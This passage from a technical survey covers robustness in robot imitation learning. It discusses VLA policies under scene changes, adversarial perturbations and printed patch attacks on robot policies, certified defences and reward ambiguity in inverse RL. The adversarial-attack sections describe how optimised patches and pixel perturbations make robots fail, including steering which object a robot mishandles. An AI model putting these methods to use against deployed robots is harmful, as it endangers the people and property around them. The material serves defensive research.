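| Camera | 47.0 | 70.5 |
| Image noise | 73.1 | 92.8 |
| Starting pose | 60.1 | 74.8 |
| Wording | 87.0 | 95.3 |
| Object layout | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| Background | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| Light | 96.3 | 95.7 |

A demonstration shows the order of steps, which still applies when the camera moves. Xu and colleagues say it doesn't help with new layouts because it also shows the objects in their old positions. Most of the benefit comes from the written part. The policy scored 84.4% with text alone and 75.7% with images alone.

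The policy also comes to depend on the demonstration. On standard LIBERO, with nothing else changed, success fell from 98.8% to 62.4% without a demonstration and to 44.9% with one from a different task. A faulty retrieval step would lower success more than most of the visual changes in the table.

The real-robot evidence is more limited, with ten runs per task and condition. When an object's colour or identity changed, StellaVLA's success rate over two tasks fell from 80% to 75%, while the control's fell by 25 percentage points. But removing the demonstration changed StellaVLA's predicted actions on recorded frames by only about 0.4% of their normal spread. This test gives little reason to attribute the real-robot result to the demonstration, although small differences can add up while the robot is running.

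In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a language model instead of the policy to find objects. They build on HarnessVLA, an existing system in which the language model (GPT-6 Astra in the main tests) controls the robot through software tools. The model locates each object in the current camera images, converts its pixels into a position in space and moves the arm there. It calls a frozen version of π0.5 to pick objects up. Bao and colleagues add RV-ICL, which lets the model look up short clips from a demonstration video, for example to see how the demonstrator held a pot. They instruct the model to use the clip only as a guide to how the action is done, and to locate every object afresh.

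On the four LIBERO-PRO suites with swapped object positions, the frozen policy alone averaged 48%. HarnessVLA without video raised this to 92%, and RV-ICL to 95.5%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the agent rather than the video. On the longest tasks with swapped positions, the clips raised success from 72% to 84%, but giving the model the whole video at once lowered it to 66%.

Bao and colleagues also report 95.8% success on LIBERO-Plus (115 of 120 episodes), against 86.7% (104 of 120) for HarnessVLA. The comparison uses only 120 of the 10,030 variants, mostly difficult ones, with 17 or 18 for each kind of change. The largest gain for a single kind of change, from 76.5% to 94.1% under new lighting, amounts to three episodes. The 95.8% isn't comparable with the 88.1% of *One View, One Action*, because the variants differ and their agent also has written notes on the unperturbed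 task. The agent needs tens to hundreds of model calls per episode.

### Intervening while the robot runs

BYOVLA, which Hancock, Ren and Majumdar introduced in 2024, leaves the policy unchanged and edits its input images. It identifies regions that are irrelevant to the task, tests whether altering them would change the policy's action, and edits only the regions where it would. The method depends on identifying irrelevant regions correctly and on making edits that don't themselves disrupt the policy's behavior.

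One can also correct the action. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VLS*, apply this to policies that generate actions by removing noise. A vision-language model divides the task into stages and writes a short program for each, which scores a proposed movement by where it takes the gripper relative to points on the relevant objects. While the frozen policy generates its action $a$, the system adds the gradient of that score $\mathcal{R}$ to the policy's own update $v$:

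$$\hat v = v + \lambda\,\nabla_a \mathcal{R}(a).$$

The strength $\lambda$ sets how far the score can pull the action away from what the policy would have done. VLS improved frozen VLAs on LIBERO-PRO by up to 13%. It relies on depth images and on the vision-language model picking the right objects, and it can only steer towards movements the policy can produce.

Both methods depend on identifying what matters in the scene, which changes during a task. Chavan and colleagues measured this change by scoring picking, lifting and placing separately. When three other objects shared the target's colour, ACT picked the right object in only 39.2% of runs. It then lifted 93.8% of the objects it had picked correctly, and placed 95.5% of those it lifted. When two other containers shared the target's shape, it picked correctly in 97.5% of runs but placed correctly in only 33.9% of the runs that reached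 the placing stage. In these scenes, ACT relied mostly on colour to choose the object and on shape to choose the container, and its motor skill was largely intact. The colours and shapes were not fully balanced, so other objects might give a different pattern.

Their remedy gives the policy a small image of the item relevant to the current step, first the object and then the container, and a trained predictor decides when to switch. They combined it with pasted distractors and a loss that directs attention to the relevant item. In the second task, with the container in a random place, the combination raised success to 88.5%, from 64.0% with pasting alone. In the first task, success was 94.5%, slightly lower than with pasting alone. On a real arm with distractors on the table, plain ACT failed all 40 trials, while the modified version succeeded in 25.

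Chavan and colleagues also compared the policies' internal features with and without competitors. Pasting alone made the features less sensitive to competitors than the full method did, but placement was worse (66.3% against 100%), and the features distinguished less clearly between a container on the left and one on the right. A policy can therefore learn to ignore distractors and still lack the position information it needs, which is a risk for any method that trains only for invariance.

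### Which changes each method covers

Most of these methods have evidence of gains for only some kinds of change. The table lists the kinds with clear gains and whether training had already included them.

| Method | Clear gains | Little or no gain | Kind of change included in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted competitors | Similar objects and containers | Other changes not tested | Yes |
| DILL | Camera, image noise, swapped views | Original scene | Yes in simulation; some new kinds on the real robot |
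| PerturBot | Objects near the wrist camera, empty grasps | Single components, within the margins | Yes on the real robot; broader changes in simulation |
| VersaCamVLA | Camera position | Textures, light and clutter | Varied views, but not the test positions |
| *One View, One Action* | Camera position, starting pose | – | No new viewpoints or starting poses recorded |
| StellaVLA | Camera, noise, starting pose, wording | Object layout, light, background | No, but it received a demonstration of the task |
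| Agent with RV-ICL | Swapped objects, mostly due to the agent | Too few trials per kind on LIBERO-Plus | No, the policy stayed frozen |

Some of the null results occur because current policies already perform well. StellaVLA had little room to improve on a control that succeeded 96% of the time under new lighting. High baseline performance doesn't explain its failure to help with object layout, where the control scored only 79%.

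Several methods now address camera changes in different ways, and two of them passed small tests on real robots. Moved objects have received less attention, although they caused some of the worst drops in performance in LIBERO-PRO. Adding decoys or altering backgrounds doesn't solve this problem, because the right action changes when the object moves. The strongest result on moved objects comes from the agent that measures where the object is and moves the arm to it before the learned policy takes over.

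## Perturbations chosen to cause failure

A tablecloth or a toy beside the cup is usually there by accident. But someone who wants the robot to fail can search for the change that harms its performance most, and that change can be much smaller than any in the robustness benchmarks.

For a policy $\pi$, an observation $o$ and the expert's action $a$, the worst-case perturbation of size $\epsilon$ is

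$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(\pi(o+\delta),\,a).$$

The most common limit on an attacker allows each pixel value to change by at most $\epsilon$. Without a limit, the attacker could just black out the image. Random noise can be as large as an attack, and a scene change such as a moved camera may alter the pixels far more, but neither is chosen for its effect on the policy.

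### How a small input change becomes a large error

If a policy's output has a sensitivity of 50 to some input, a change of 0.01 in that input changes the action by $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$. In an image, this sensitivity is usually spread across many pixels. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 21,168 numbers. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of them and each weight has size 50/21,168, or about 0.0024. Changing one number by 0.01 then has almost no effect, but if an attacker changes all of them by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the output, the effects add up to 0.5. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical change is only $0.5/\sqrt{21{,}168}$, or about 0.003.

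Repeating the perturbation makes this worse. If the extra 0.5 moves a gripper 0.5 mm to the left at every step, the gripper is 5 mm off after ten steps. A policy that corrects half its error at each step would hold the error at 1 mm, provided the perturbation doesn't also disrupt the correction. *TaSIL* (2022) relies on this kind of stability, in which bounded disturbances have bounded effects, to limit how far an imitator can stray from the expert.

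Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, measured the effect of repeating the same error by disturbing π0's actions. On LIBERO, random noise of up to 0.04 in each part of the action lowered the success rate from 96.0% to 63.5%. A constant offset of only 0.03 lowered it to 23.0%.

### What the attacker knows

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked five kinds of cloned policy on three simulated tasks. For each policy they computed a fixed pattern in advance and added it to every camera image, changing no pixel by more than a sixteenth of its range. The table shows success rates in percent, over 150 runs each, before and after a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the trained network's weights.

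| Policy | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a nut on a rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 97 → 7 | 76 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM-GMM) | 95 → 0 | 90 → 5 | 51 → 0 |
| Implicit cloning | 76 → 69 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Diffusion Policy | 100 → 47 | 97 → 0 | 96 → 1 |
| Transformer (VQ-BeT) | 100 → 41 | 97 → 1 | 59 → 2 |

Implicit cloning, which scores many candidate actions and takes the best, withstood the attack on the cube task. On the other two tasks it rarely succeeded even without the attack, so its success rate could hardly fall. The 47% and 41% figures are rough because results varied by about 35 points between random seeds.

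Diffusion Policy still succeeded at least 96% of the time on every task under random patterns of the same size, so its failures under attack came from the choice of pattern. But random noise alone cut the recurrent network's success on the cube task to 41%, so the choice of pattern doesn't explain all of its losses on that task.

Kalra and colleagues also tested attackers who know less about the policy. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows the policy's type and architecture but has to compute the pattern on a separately trained copy. In a black-box attack, the attacker computes the pattern on a different type of policy. Patterns sometimes transferred between policies, but not reliably. On the can task, a pattern made for Diffusion Policy cut the success rate of plain cloning to 1% and that of VQ-BeT to 50%. On the nut task, a pattern made for plain cloning left Diffusion Policy at 93%.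 Transfer was weakest on the cube task, where even a second Diffusion Policy kept a success rate of 97%. All five policy types used the same kind of image encoder, which may have helped the patterns transfer.

### Printed patches

Adding a pattern to every image requires access to the camera feed, whereas a patch attack only requires placing a printed pattern where the robot will see it. The printed pattern can look like anything but can cover only a limited area. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) assumes that the attacker can't change the network, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. It considers both attackers who have the network's weights and attackers who can only submit inputs and observe the predicted actions. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who sees only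 the beginning of a run. Its fixed patches still significantly lowered success in simulation and on real robots.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) used full access to OpenVLA to cut the model's average success in the LIBERO simulator to 0.5%, but found transfer to π0 substantially harder because the two models differ in architecture and training. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues made patches using only FastWAM, a world-action model, and tested them unchanged on four other policies. The simulated patch was 25 cm square and lay under an object the robot had to move. The table gives each policy's average success in percent over 400 runs with one of the paper's two optimised patches. The first three policies are world-action models and the last two are VLAs.

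| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 |

The random patch accounts for about half of FastWAM's loss, so any unfamiliar square under the object does considerable harm. For the other four policies, it accounts for between a tenth and a quarter.

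The patch's effect also depended on its position, with the same optimised patch leaving success rates between 50.5% and 91.0% at three fixed places on the table. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object. Only 7 of 300 runs succeeded, but in 265 of the 293 failures the robot had finished moving the first object. An attacker can therefore choose which object the robot will mishandle by moving the patch.

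Printed copies of these patches also disrupted a real robot. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a physical patch attack on π0.5 cut success in a pick-and-place task from nine trials in ten to four in ten.

### Training against the worst case

RobustVLA adds two terms to the ordinary imitation loss. Simplified, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\theta(o,a)+\lambda_{\text{out}}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell_\theta(o,a+\delta)+\lambda_{\text{in}}\max_{\omega}\ell_\theta(\omega(o),a)\Big].$$

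The $\delta$ term alters the demonstrated action, within a small limit, in whichever way the network currently fits worst. Training on these altered actions as well as the originals makes the network less brittle when its own actions are slightly off. The $\omega$ term alters the input without changing its meaning, for example by rotating the image or rewording the instruction, and keeps the demonstrated action as the target. Training favours the kinds of alteration that currently raise the loss most, while still using the others.

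Guo and colleagues tested the resulting policy on 17 kinds of disturbance in LIBERO. Average success rose from 62.6% for π0 to 76.6%, while success without disturbance fell from 96.0% to 95.5%. Most of the gain came from the input term. With that term alone, average success was 71.7%, compared with 64.8% with the action term alone. Across the five kinds of action noise, average success rose only from 44.5% to 53.3%. Doubling the limit on $\delta$ did not improve success under action noise, and it lowered success without disturbance to 93.9%.

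On one real task, RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5% of disturbed trials with 25 demonstrations. π0 succeeded in 37.5% with the same data and 65.0% with 100 demonstrations, so more data helped π0 but still left it below RobustVLA.

These tests used preset or random disturbances, not ones chosen to hurt the finished policy most. The results therefore show broad robustness to noise but little about how the policies would handle a determined attacker. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) cites evidence that policies trained against an adversary may still be sensitive to changes not tailored to them.

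RobustVLA's undisturbed performance fell only slightly, but other methods may lose more. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) proved that a controller relying on learned perception faces a trade-off between accuracy under familiar conditions and robustness when the sensor's statistics change.

### What a certificate covers

A defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate is a proof that covers all attacks within a stated limit. The simplest kind bounds the policy's steepness by proving that an input change of size $\epsilon$ changes the action by at most $L\epsilon$. With $L = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the action changes by at most 0.5. The bound is useful only if $L$ is small and the robot can tolerate an error of $L\epsilon$ at every step.

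CertVLA certifies VLAs against patches without bounding their steepness. It uses a set of masks, each hiding one square of the image, arranged so that at least one of them completely hides any patch up to a certain size. Nobody needs to know which one. The system proceeds as follows:

1. It hides one square and computes the policy's action.
2. It hides each possible second square as well and checks that the action stays within a calibrated tolerance.
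3. If every check passes, the robot executes the action from step 1. Otherwise it tries another first square.

One of the second squares must have covered the patch, so the executed action is close to one the policy would have chosen with the patch covered, whatever was printed on it. If every decision in a run passes, the certificate covers the whole run.

The certificate guarantees that the policy's actions are consistent, but not that it lifts the cup. Lu and colleagues prove task success only under the further condition that every run of such consistent actions succeeds. If a policy handles partly hidden images badly, its actions can be consistent and still wrong.

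In simulated patch attacks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94.0% of defended runs, and every success was certified. π0 succeeded in 83.5%, but only 61.8% of runs were both successful and certified. On the real robot, the defence raised successes under attack from four to six out of ten trials, with three certified.

The protection also has practical limits. With 64 masks, fully checking a single decision could take over 4,000 runs of the policy, although the system stops checking a first square as soon as that square fails. The protection holds only if the patch stays within the size limit in every camera image. A patch on the table appears larger in the wrist camera's image as the gripper comes down, so it may exceed the limit as the robot reaches for the object.

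Other certificates cover different problems. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the reward of policies that add random noise to their observations, given a limit on the total perturbation over a run. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) covers imitation policies, but its guarantees require stability and smoothness conditions and don't extend to worst-case camera images.

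### Whether this is causal confusion

Adversarial sensitivity and causal confusion can each occur without the other, but causal confusion can cause adversarial sensitivity. If a policy relies on irrelevant pixels, an attacker can manipulate them. For example, if a policy brakes when the dashboard light is on, anyone who can switch on the light can make it brake.

Suppose the right action is 50 times the cup's distance from some reference point. A policy that follows this rule exactly uses only the true cause, yet an error of 0.01 in the measured distance still changes its action by 0.5. Making the policy less sensitive to distance would make it imitate less accurately. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recall a related result from control theory in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*. Controllers that are optimal under ordinary noise can be arbitrarily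 fragile to small changes in the machine's dynamics, even though no irrelevant input is involved.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) found the same separation in classifiers. Its networks had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, which depends only on the point's distance from the centre. The networks were very accurate, but most correctly classified points had a misclassified point close by. The paper attributes this to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces combined with the networks' small remaining error rate.

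Now take a policy that is confused but not steep. In the earlier example of the cup and the bowl, where $c = b$ in every demonstration, any policy of the form

$$u = (1-v)\,c + v\,b$$

fits the recordings when the right action is $u = c$. With $v = 0.5$, an error of 1 mm in the bowl's measured position moves the arm by only half a millimetre. If someone moves the bowl 20 cm, the arm misses the cup by 10 cm.

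Training against an adversary can even make this confusion worse. If the attacker can change the two measurements by a combined (Euclidean) distance of $\epsilon$, the largest possible change in the action is

$$\epsilon\sqrt{(1-v)^2+v^2}.$$

This equals $\epsilon$ for the policy that uses only the cup, and about $0.71\epsilon$ for the policy that relies equally on both. Relying on both forces the attacker to split the perturbation between them, so the training favours using the bowl as well. If the attacker can instead change *each* measurement by up to $\epsilon$, the worst case is $\epsilon$ for every $v$ between 0 and 1, and the bowl no longer helps. It helps again if the network receives the bowl's position on a larger scale than the cup's, because the same $\epsilon$ is then a smaller relative change.

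Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, derived this pattern for linear models and then tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers. One test used pictures in which land birds usually appeared over land and water birds over water. Compared with ordinary classifiers, all ten trained against a combined limit were hurt more when that link was broken, as were six of the ten trained against a per-pixel limit. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that training with per-pixel perturbations can instead reduce reliance on the irrelevant feature if its correlation with the label is moderate, or if the relevant feature is easy to learn. Their evidence comes from linear theory and synthetic data. The two papers refute the claim that the two faults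 are always the same, but neither tested robot policies, so they don't show whether adversarial training would make a robot rely more or less on irrelevant features.

The patches are a harder case. A printed square under the cup is a nuisance feature, and a policy that responds to it has failed by de Haan and colleagues' standard, since the expert would have ignored it. But the square appeared in no demonstration, so the policy can't have learned that it predicts the expert's action. More likely, the square disturbs the features the policy uses to find real objects. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) deliberately does something similar, using patches that exploit how policies recognise the robot's own arm. The arm's position is a legitimate cause of the next action, so a mask that removed every irrelevant input would have to keep it.

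An engineer can test for the two faults separately. The first test is to move the bowl a realistic distance, leaving the cup in place, to see whether the policy relies on the bowl. The second is to search for small changes to the cup's pixels alone that make the policy fail, to see how sensitive it is to them. If only the second test causes failures, collecting demonstrations with the bowl in new places is unlikely to help.

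## Inverse reinforcement learning and rewards that depend on irrelevant features

Researchers hope that a reward learned by IRL will carry over to new settings better than a policy would. If it does, an engineer can rearrange the table or fit a different arm, then retrain the robot with the same reward for lifting the cup to get a policy that suits the new setting. But many rewards fit the same demonstrations, and not all of them carry over.

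### Several rewards for one corridor

Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor. In every demonstration, an expert drives it rightward to a green mark in cell 5 and then keeps pressing the right button against the end wall. At least three rewards explain these demonstrations perfectly: a point for each step on the green mark, a point for each step in cell 5, or a point for each press of the right button.

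If the mark is in cell 1 and the robot starts in cell 3, only the reward for the mark sends the robot left. The other two send it to cell 5, where a cloned policy that had learned to press right would also go. If IRL infers either of those two rewards, it gains nothing over cloning, because the reward contains the same shortcut as the cloned policy. More recordings with the mark in cell 5 don't help, but a single recording with the mark to the robot's left rules out both wrong rewards.

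Even a correct reward helps with a moved goal only if the agent practises with the goal in new places. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lay on the right during training. Agents rewarded for reaching the coin could still learn to run right.

### Shaping, and why it can break

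Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the ambiguity to reward shaping, which changes a reward $r$ without changing the best policy:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, the discount factor $\gamma$ (below 1) makes later rewards count for less, and $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a whole run the added terms cancel in pairs:

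$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The shaping changes the total reward by an amount that depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence. An expert would therefore behave the same with or without the shaping, so we can't infer $\Phi$ from any recording of the expert's behavior.

Problems arise when a learner stores the shaping as a reward for actions. In the corridor, let $\gamma = 0.9$, let $\Phi$ be the cell number, and let the true reward be one point for each step in cell 5. From cell 3, pressing right leads to cell 4 and adds $0.9\times4-3 = 0.6$, while pressing left leads to cell 2 and adds $0.9\times2-3=-1.2$. If the learner attaches these amounts to the buttons, it does no harm in this corridor.

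Then somebody swaps the motor wires, so the right button moves the robot left. Under the stored reward, the robot now does best to press right until it reaches cell 1 and then keep pressing right against the wall, for 0.8 points a step. If the learner had stored the shaping as a function of the two cells, the terms would still cancel, because the sum above doesn't depend on how the robot gets from one cell to the next.

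### A reward that depends only on the state

The method that Fu and colleagues propose, adversarial IRL (AIRL), builds the distinction into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

In this section, $D$ is the estimated probability that a moment came from the expert, the reverse of the convention used for GAIL earlier. The networks $g$ and $h$ train together, and the part of $f$ that contains $h$ can absorb the shaping. The engineer then keeps only $g$, which receives the state but not the action. Without this structure, the ideal $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so an agent that optimises $f$ in a new setting is rewarded for repeating what the expert did in the old one.

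Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward $g(s)$ equals the true one up to a constant, and so has the same optimal policy under any dynamics, if three conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward reproduces the expert's policy in the training environment.
- The training dynamics are decomposable. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them, and every state must be linked to every other.

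A corridor in which the robot has to move one cell at every step violates the last condition, because the robot alternates between odd and even cells. Let $\Phi$ be 1 on odd cells and 0 on even ones. The shaping term is then $-1$ when the robot leaves an odd cell and $+0.9$ when it leaves an even one. Because the term depends only on the current cell, $g$ can absorb it. If $g$ does so, a new robot that can stand still earns 0.9 a step by staying on any even cell, but $1-1=0$ by staying on the mark in cell 5. An end wall that the robot can bump into prevents this, because the robot can then reach both cell 4 and cell 5 from cell 5.

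(Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward which is safe under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This seems too strong, since shaping that depends on both $s$ and $s'$ cancels under any dynamics.)

In tests on small random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward. When the dynamics changed, this reward still led to the best policy, while a reward that also depended on the action did only slightly better than random behaviour. In a simulated maze, the agent first had to go left around a wall, which was then moved so that the agent had to go right. After the change, only the reward that depended on state alone consistently got the agent to the goal.

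The hardest test used the simulated four-legged Ant. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from an ant that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy with the learned reward. The disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which the original had never done. Its average return over five runs was 130.3, compared with 315.5 when trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact ant scored −58.8 on the disabled one, and an older adversarial IRL method scored about −44. The learned reward was therefore good enough to train the disabled ant to move forwards, but it was still a poor substitute for the true one.

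Using only states can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On the unmodified HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that also used actions and 1,811 for the expert.

The theorem and these tests cover changes in how the agent or the world moves, but not changes in where the green mark is placed. The rewards "on the mark" and "in cell 5" both depend only on the state, and they differ only when the mark is not in cell 5. The theorem assumes that the learned reward reproduces the expert's choices in those states too, but recordings with a fixed mark contain no such choices. Removing the action from the reward therefore rules out "press right" but not "go to cell 5".

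### How little the demonstrations guarantee

Uncertain outcomes add another kind of ambiguity. Suppose a careful grasp drops the cup 10% of the time and a hasty one 50%. With a true reward of 1 for a lifted cup, careful grasps earn 0.9 on average and hasty ones 0.5. Now take a perverse reward that pays nothing for a lifted cup, 9 for a cup dropped after a careful grasp and 1 for a cup dropped after a hasty one. Its averages are also 0.9 and 0.5, so no demonstration with this cup can expose it. If a wet cup slips from 95% of hasty grasps and still from 10% of careful ones, the perverse reward pays 0.95 on average for being hasty and 0.9 for being careful. (A reward that depended only on whether the cup ended up lifted or dropped would have to be the true one to match both of the original averages.)

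Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with an expert's demonstrations under each of the three usual assumptions about the expert. The first is that the expert always acts optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, is that the expert chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the expected total reward after that action and $\beta$ sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. The third is that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. In all three cases, the ambiguity about the reward is harmless if the engineer uses the inferred reward in the same environment, but this is not guaranteed if the dynamics or the discount factor differ at all.

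Their measure of distance between two rewards runs from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. After a change in the dynamics of even one state, however slight, rewards that fit the same demonstrations can be at a distance of 1. The reason is easiest to see for the discount factor. If the expert discounts by $\gamma_1$ and the new agent by $\gamma_2$, the shaping term splits into two parts:

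$$\gamma_1\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = \big[\gamma_2\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracket is harmless shaping for the new agent, but the last term is a real reward for visiting $s'$. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and $\Phi = 1{,}000$ in some irrelevant state, the agent gets a reward of 10 for each visit to that state. The demonstrations don't limit the size of $\Phi$, so this error can be arbitrarily large.

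These results concern the worst reward that fits, and a learning algorithm may well pick a better one. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the candidate rewards can help, provided the true reward is among them. AIRL restricts them to functions of the state, which is why its positive theorem doesn't contradict these negative ones.

### A wrong model of the expert

People's behavior doesn't exactly match any of the three assumptions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how wrong the inferred reward can be as a result. Getting $\beta$ wrong by any amount does no harm, because it only rescales the reward. But even the smallest error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics means the inferred reward is no longer guaranteed to lie within a distance of 0.5 of the true one.

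A small error in the observed behaviour can even reverse the inferred reward. Suppose one reward makes action A worth 0.02 more than action B, and the opposite reward makes it worth 0.02 less. With $\beta=1$, the expert picks A 50.5% of the time under the first reward and 49.5% under the second. The frequency measured from 1,000 choices is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points, so that many choices are too few to tell the two rewards apart reliably.

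A skilled demonstrator who nearly always picks A leaves no such doubt. The result therefore matters most for choices on which the expert was almost indifferent, and those choices may become important in a new setting. Skalse and Abate also focus mainly on finding out what people want. A wrong reward that produces the right behaviour may be good enough for imitation, but it is not enough for an engineer who wants the reward to carry over to a new setting.

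Demonstrations from several environments reduce the ambiguity. In the corridor, when the wires are swapped, the expert presses left to reach the mark, which rules out a reward for pressing right. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recent work shows that demonstrations under two sufficiently different dynamics can be enough. The paper itself contributes algorithms that choose which dynamics to ask the expert about next, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need.

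Two training environments can meet the formal condition for identifying the reward and still be too similar to recover it reliably from imperfect data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two states, in which the expert wants to be in state 1. In one training environment, actions have no effect on where the agent goes, and in the other their effect can be very small. When the effect is small, experts with opposite aims behave almost identically, so a learner with slightly imperfect data may recover exactly the opposite of the true reward. In a new environment where actions do determine the next state, an agent trained on the reversed reward falls about 4.81 short of the best possible value.

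### Why a discriminator turns to irrelevant features

In adversarial imitation, the reward changes as the agent learns, and this creates a problem of its own. Let $x$ be a relevant feature, such as whether the block is in the air, and $z$ a nuisance feature, such as the brightness of the image. If the two are independent among the expert's frames and among the agent's, the ideal discriminator satisfies

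$$\log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log\frac{P_E(x)}{P_A(x)}+\log\frac{P_E(z)}{P_A(z)},$$

where $P_E$ and $P_A$ are the frequencies among expert and agent frames. Suppose the block is in the air in 80% of the expert's frames and, early in training, in 1% of the agent's. A block in the air then adds $\log 80\approx4.4$ to the score. Once the agent also has the block in the air in 80% of its frames, it adds nothing. If 90% of the expert's frames are bright and only 10% of the agent's, brightness adds about 2.2 from beginning to end. The better the agent gets, the more the discriminator's output depends on the lighting.

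If $z$ alone is enough to identify the agent's frames, $D$ is near 0 for all of them. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is then near zero whether or not the arm has lifted anything, so the agent has nothing to learn from. A robot can't change the brightness of the room or where the blocks were when the episode began, whereas an image generator trained adversarially can change every pixel it produces.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed this with a simulated arm that had to lift a red block, using 100 human demonstrations. The arm earned one point for each step with the task solved, up to a maximum of 200. They then added two irrelevant blocks, one blue and one green. The discriminator learned to recognise the expert's recordings perfectly by memorising the 100 starting arrangements of the blocks. Behavioural cloning, which has no discriminator,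 did about as well as before.

Their remedy, TRAIL, uses two constraining sets, one of expert frames and one of agent frames, chosen so that only irrelevant features can distinguish them. In practice these are the first ten frames of each episode, in which the arm has hardly done anything yet. The discriminator maximises

$$G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)\ge\tfrac12\big]\;G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A),$$

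where $G$ is the usual discriminator objective, $s_E$ and $s_A$ are ordinary frames, and the hats mark frames from the constraining sets. Whenever the discriminator does no worse than chance on the early frames, the second term reverses its training on them. It has to unlearn the block arrangement but can still use the position of the red block later on, when the arm is lifting it.

TRAIL also ends an agent's episode early when the discriminator's score suggests success. This keeps successful frames rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator can still use success to distinguish the expert from the agent. Żołna and colleagues gave GAIL the same early stopping for a fairer comparison. The table shows the best reward in the first 12 hours of training, with and without random changes to the discriminator's training images.

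| Method | One block | Two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 30 |
| GAIL with early stopping, unaltered images | 115 | 5 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 180 |
| TRAIL, unaltered images | 165 | 10 |

GAIL without early stopping usually learned nothing with the extra blocks. When the images were altered, adding the constraint raised the result from 30 to 180. Both were needed, since TRAIL fell to 10 without the altered images. Making the discriminator less sensitive in general is not enough either, because it needs the blocks' positions to detect whether the arm has lifted the red one.

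To check whether the starting positions caused the failure, Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training episodes from block arrangements copied from the demonstrations. The arrangement then no longer revealed whether the agent or the demonstrator was in control. GAIL with early stopping did much better, even though it was still evaluated on ordinary random arrangements. Because this experiment changed the suspected feature itself, it supports their explanation more directly than TRAIL's higher score does.

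They also recorded 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. GAIL's discriminator soon scored the training demonstrations near 1 but the new ones below 0.5, so it classified the human expert's new demonstrations as the agent's. TRAIL's discriminator scored both groups similarly. Comparing scores on training and held-out demonstrations is easy and doesn't require knowing which features are irrelevant.

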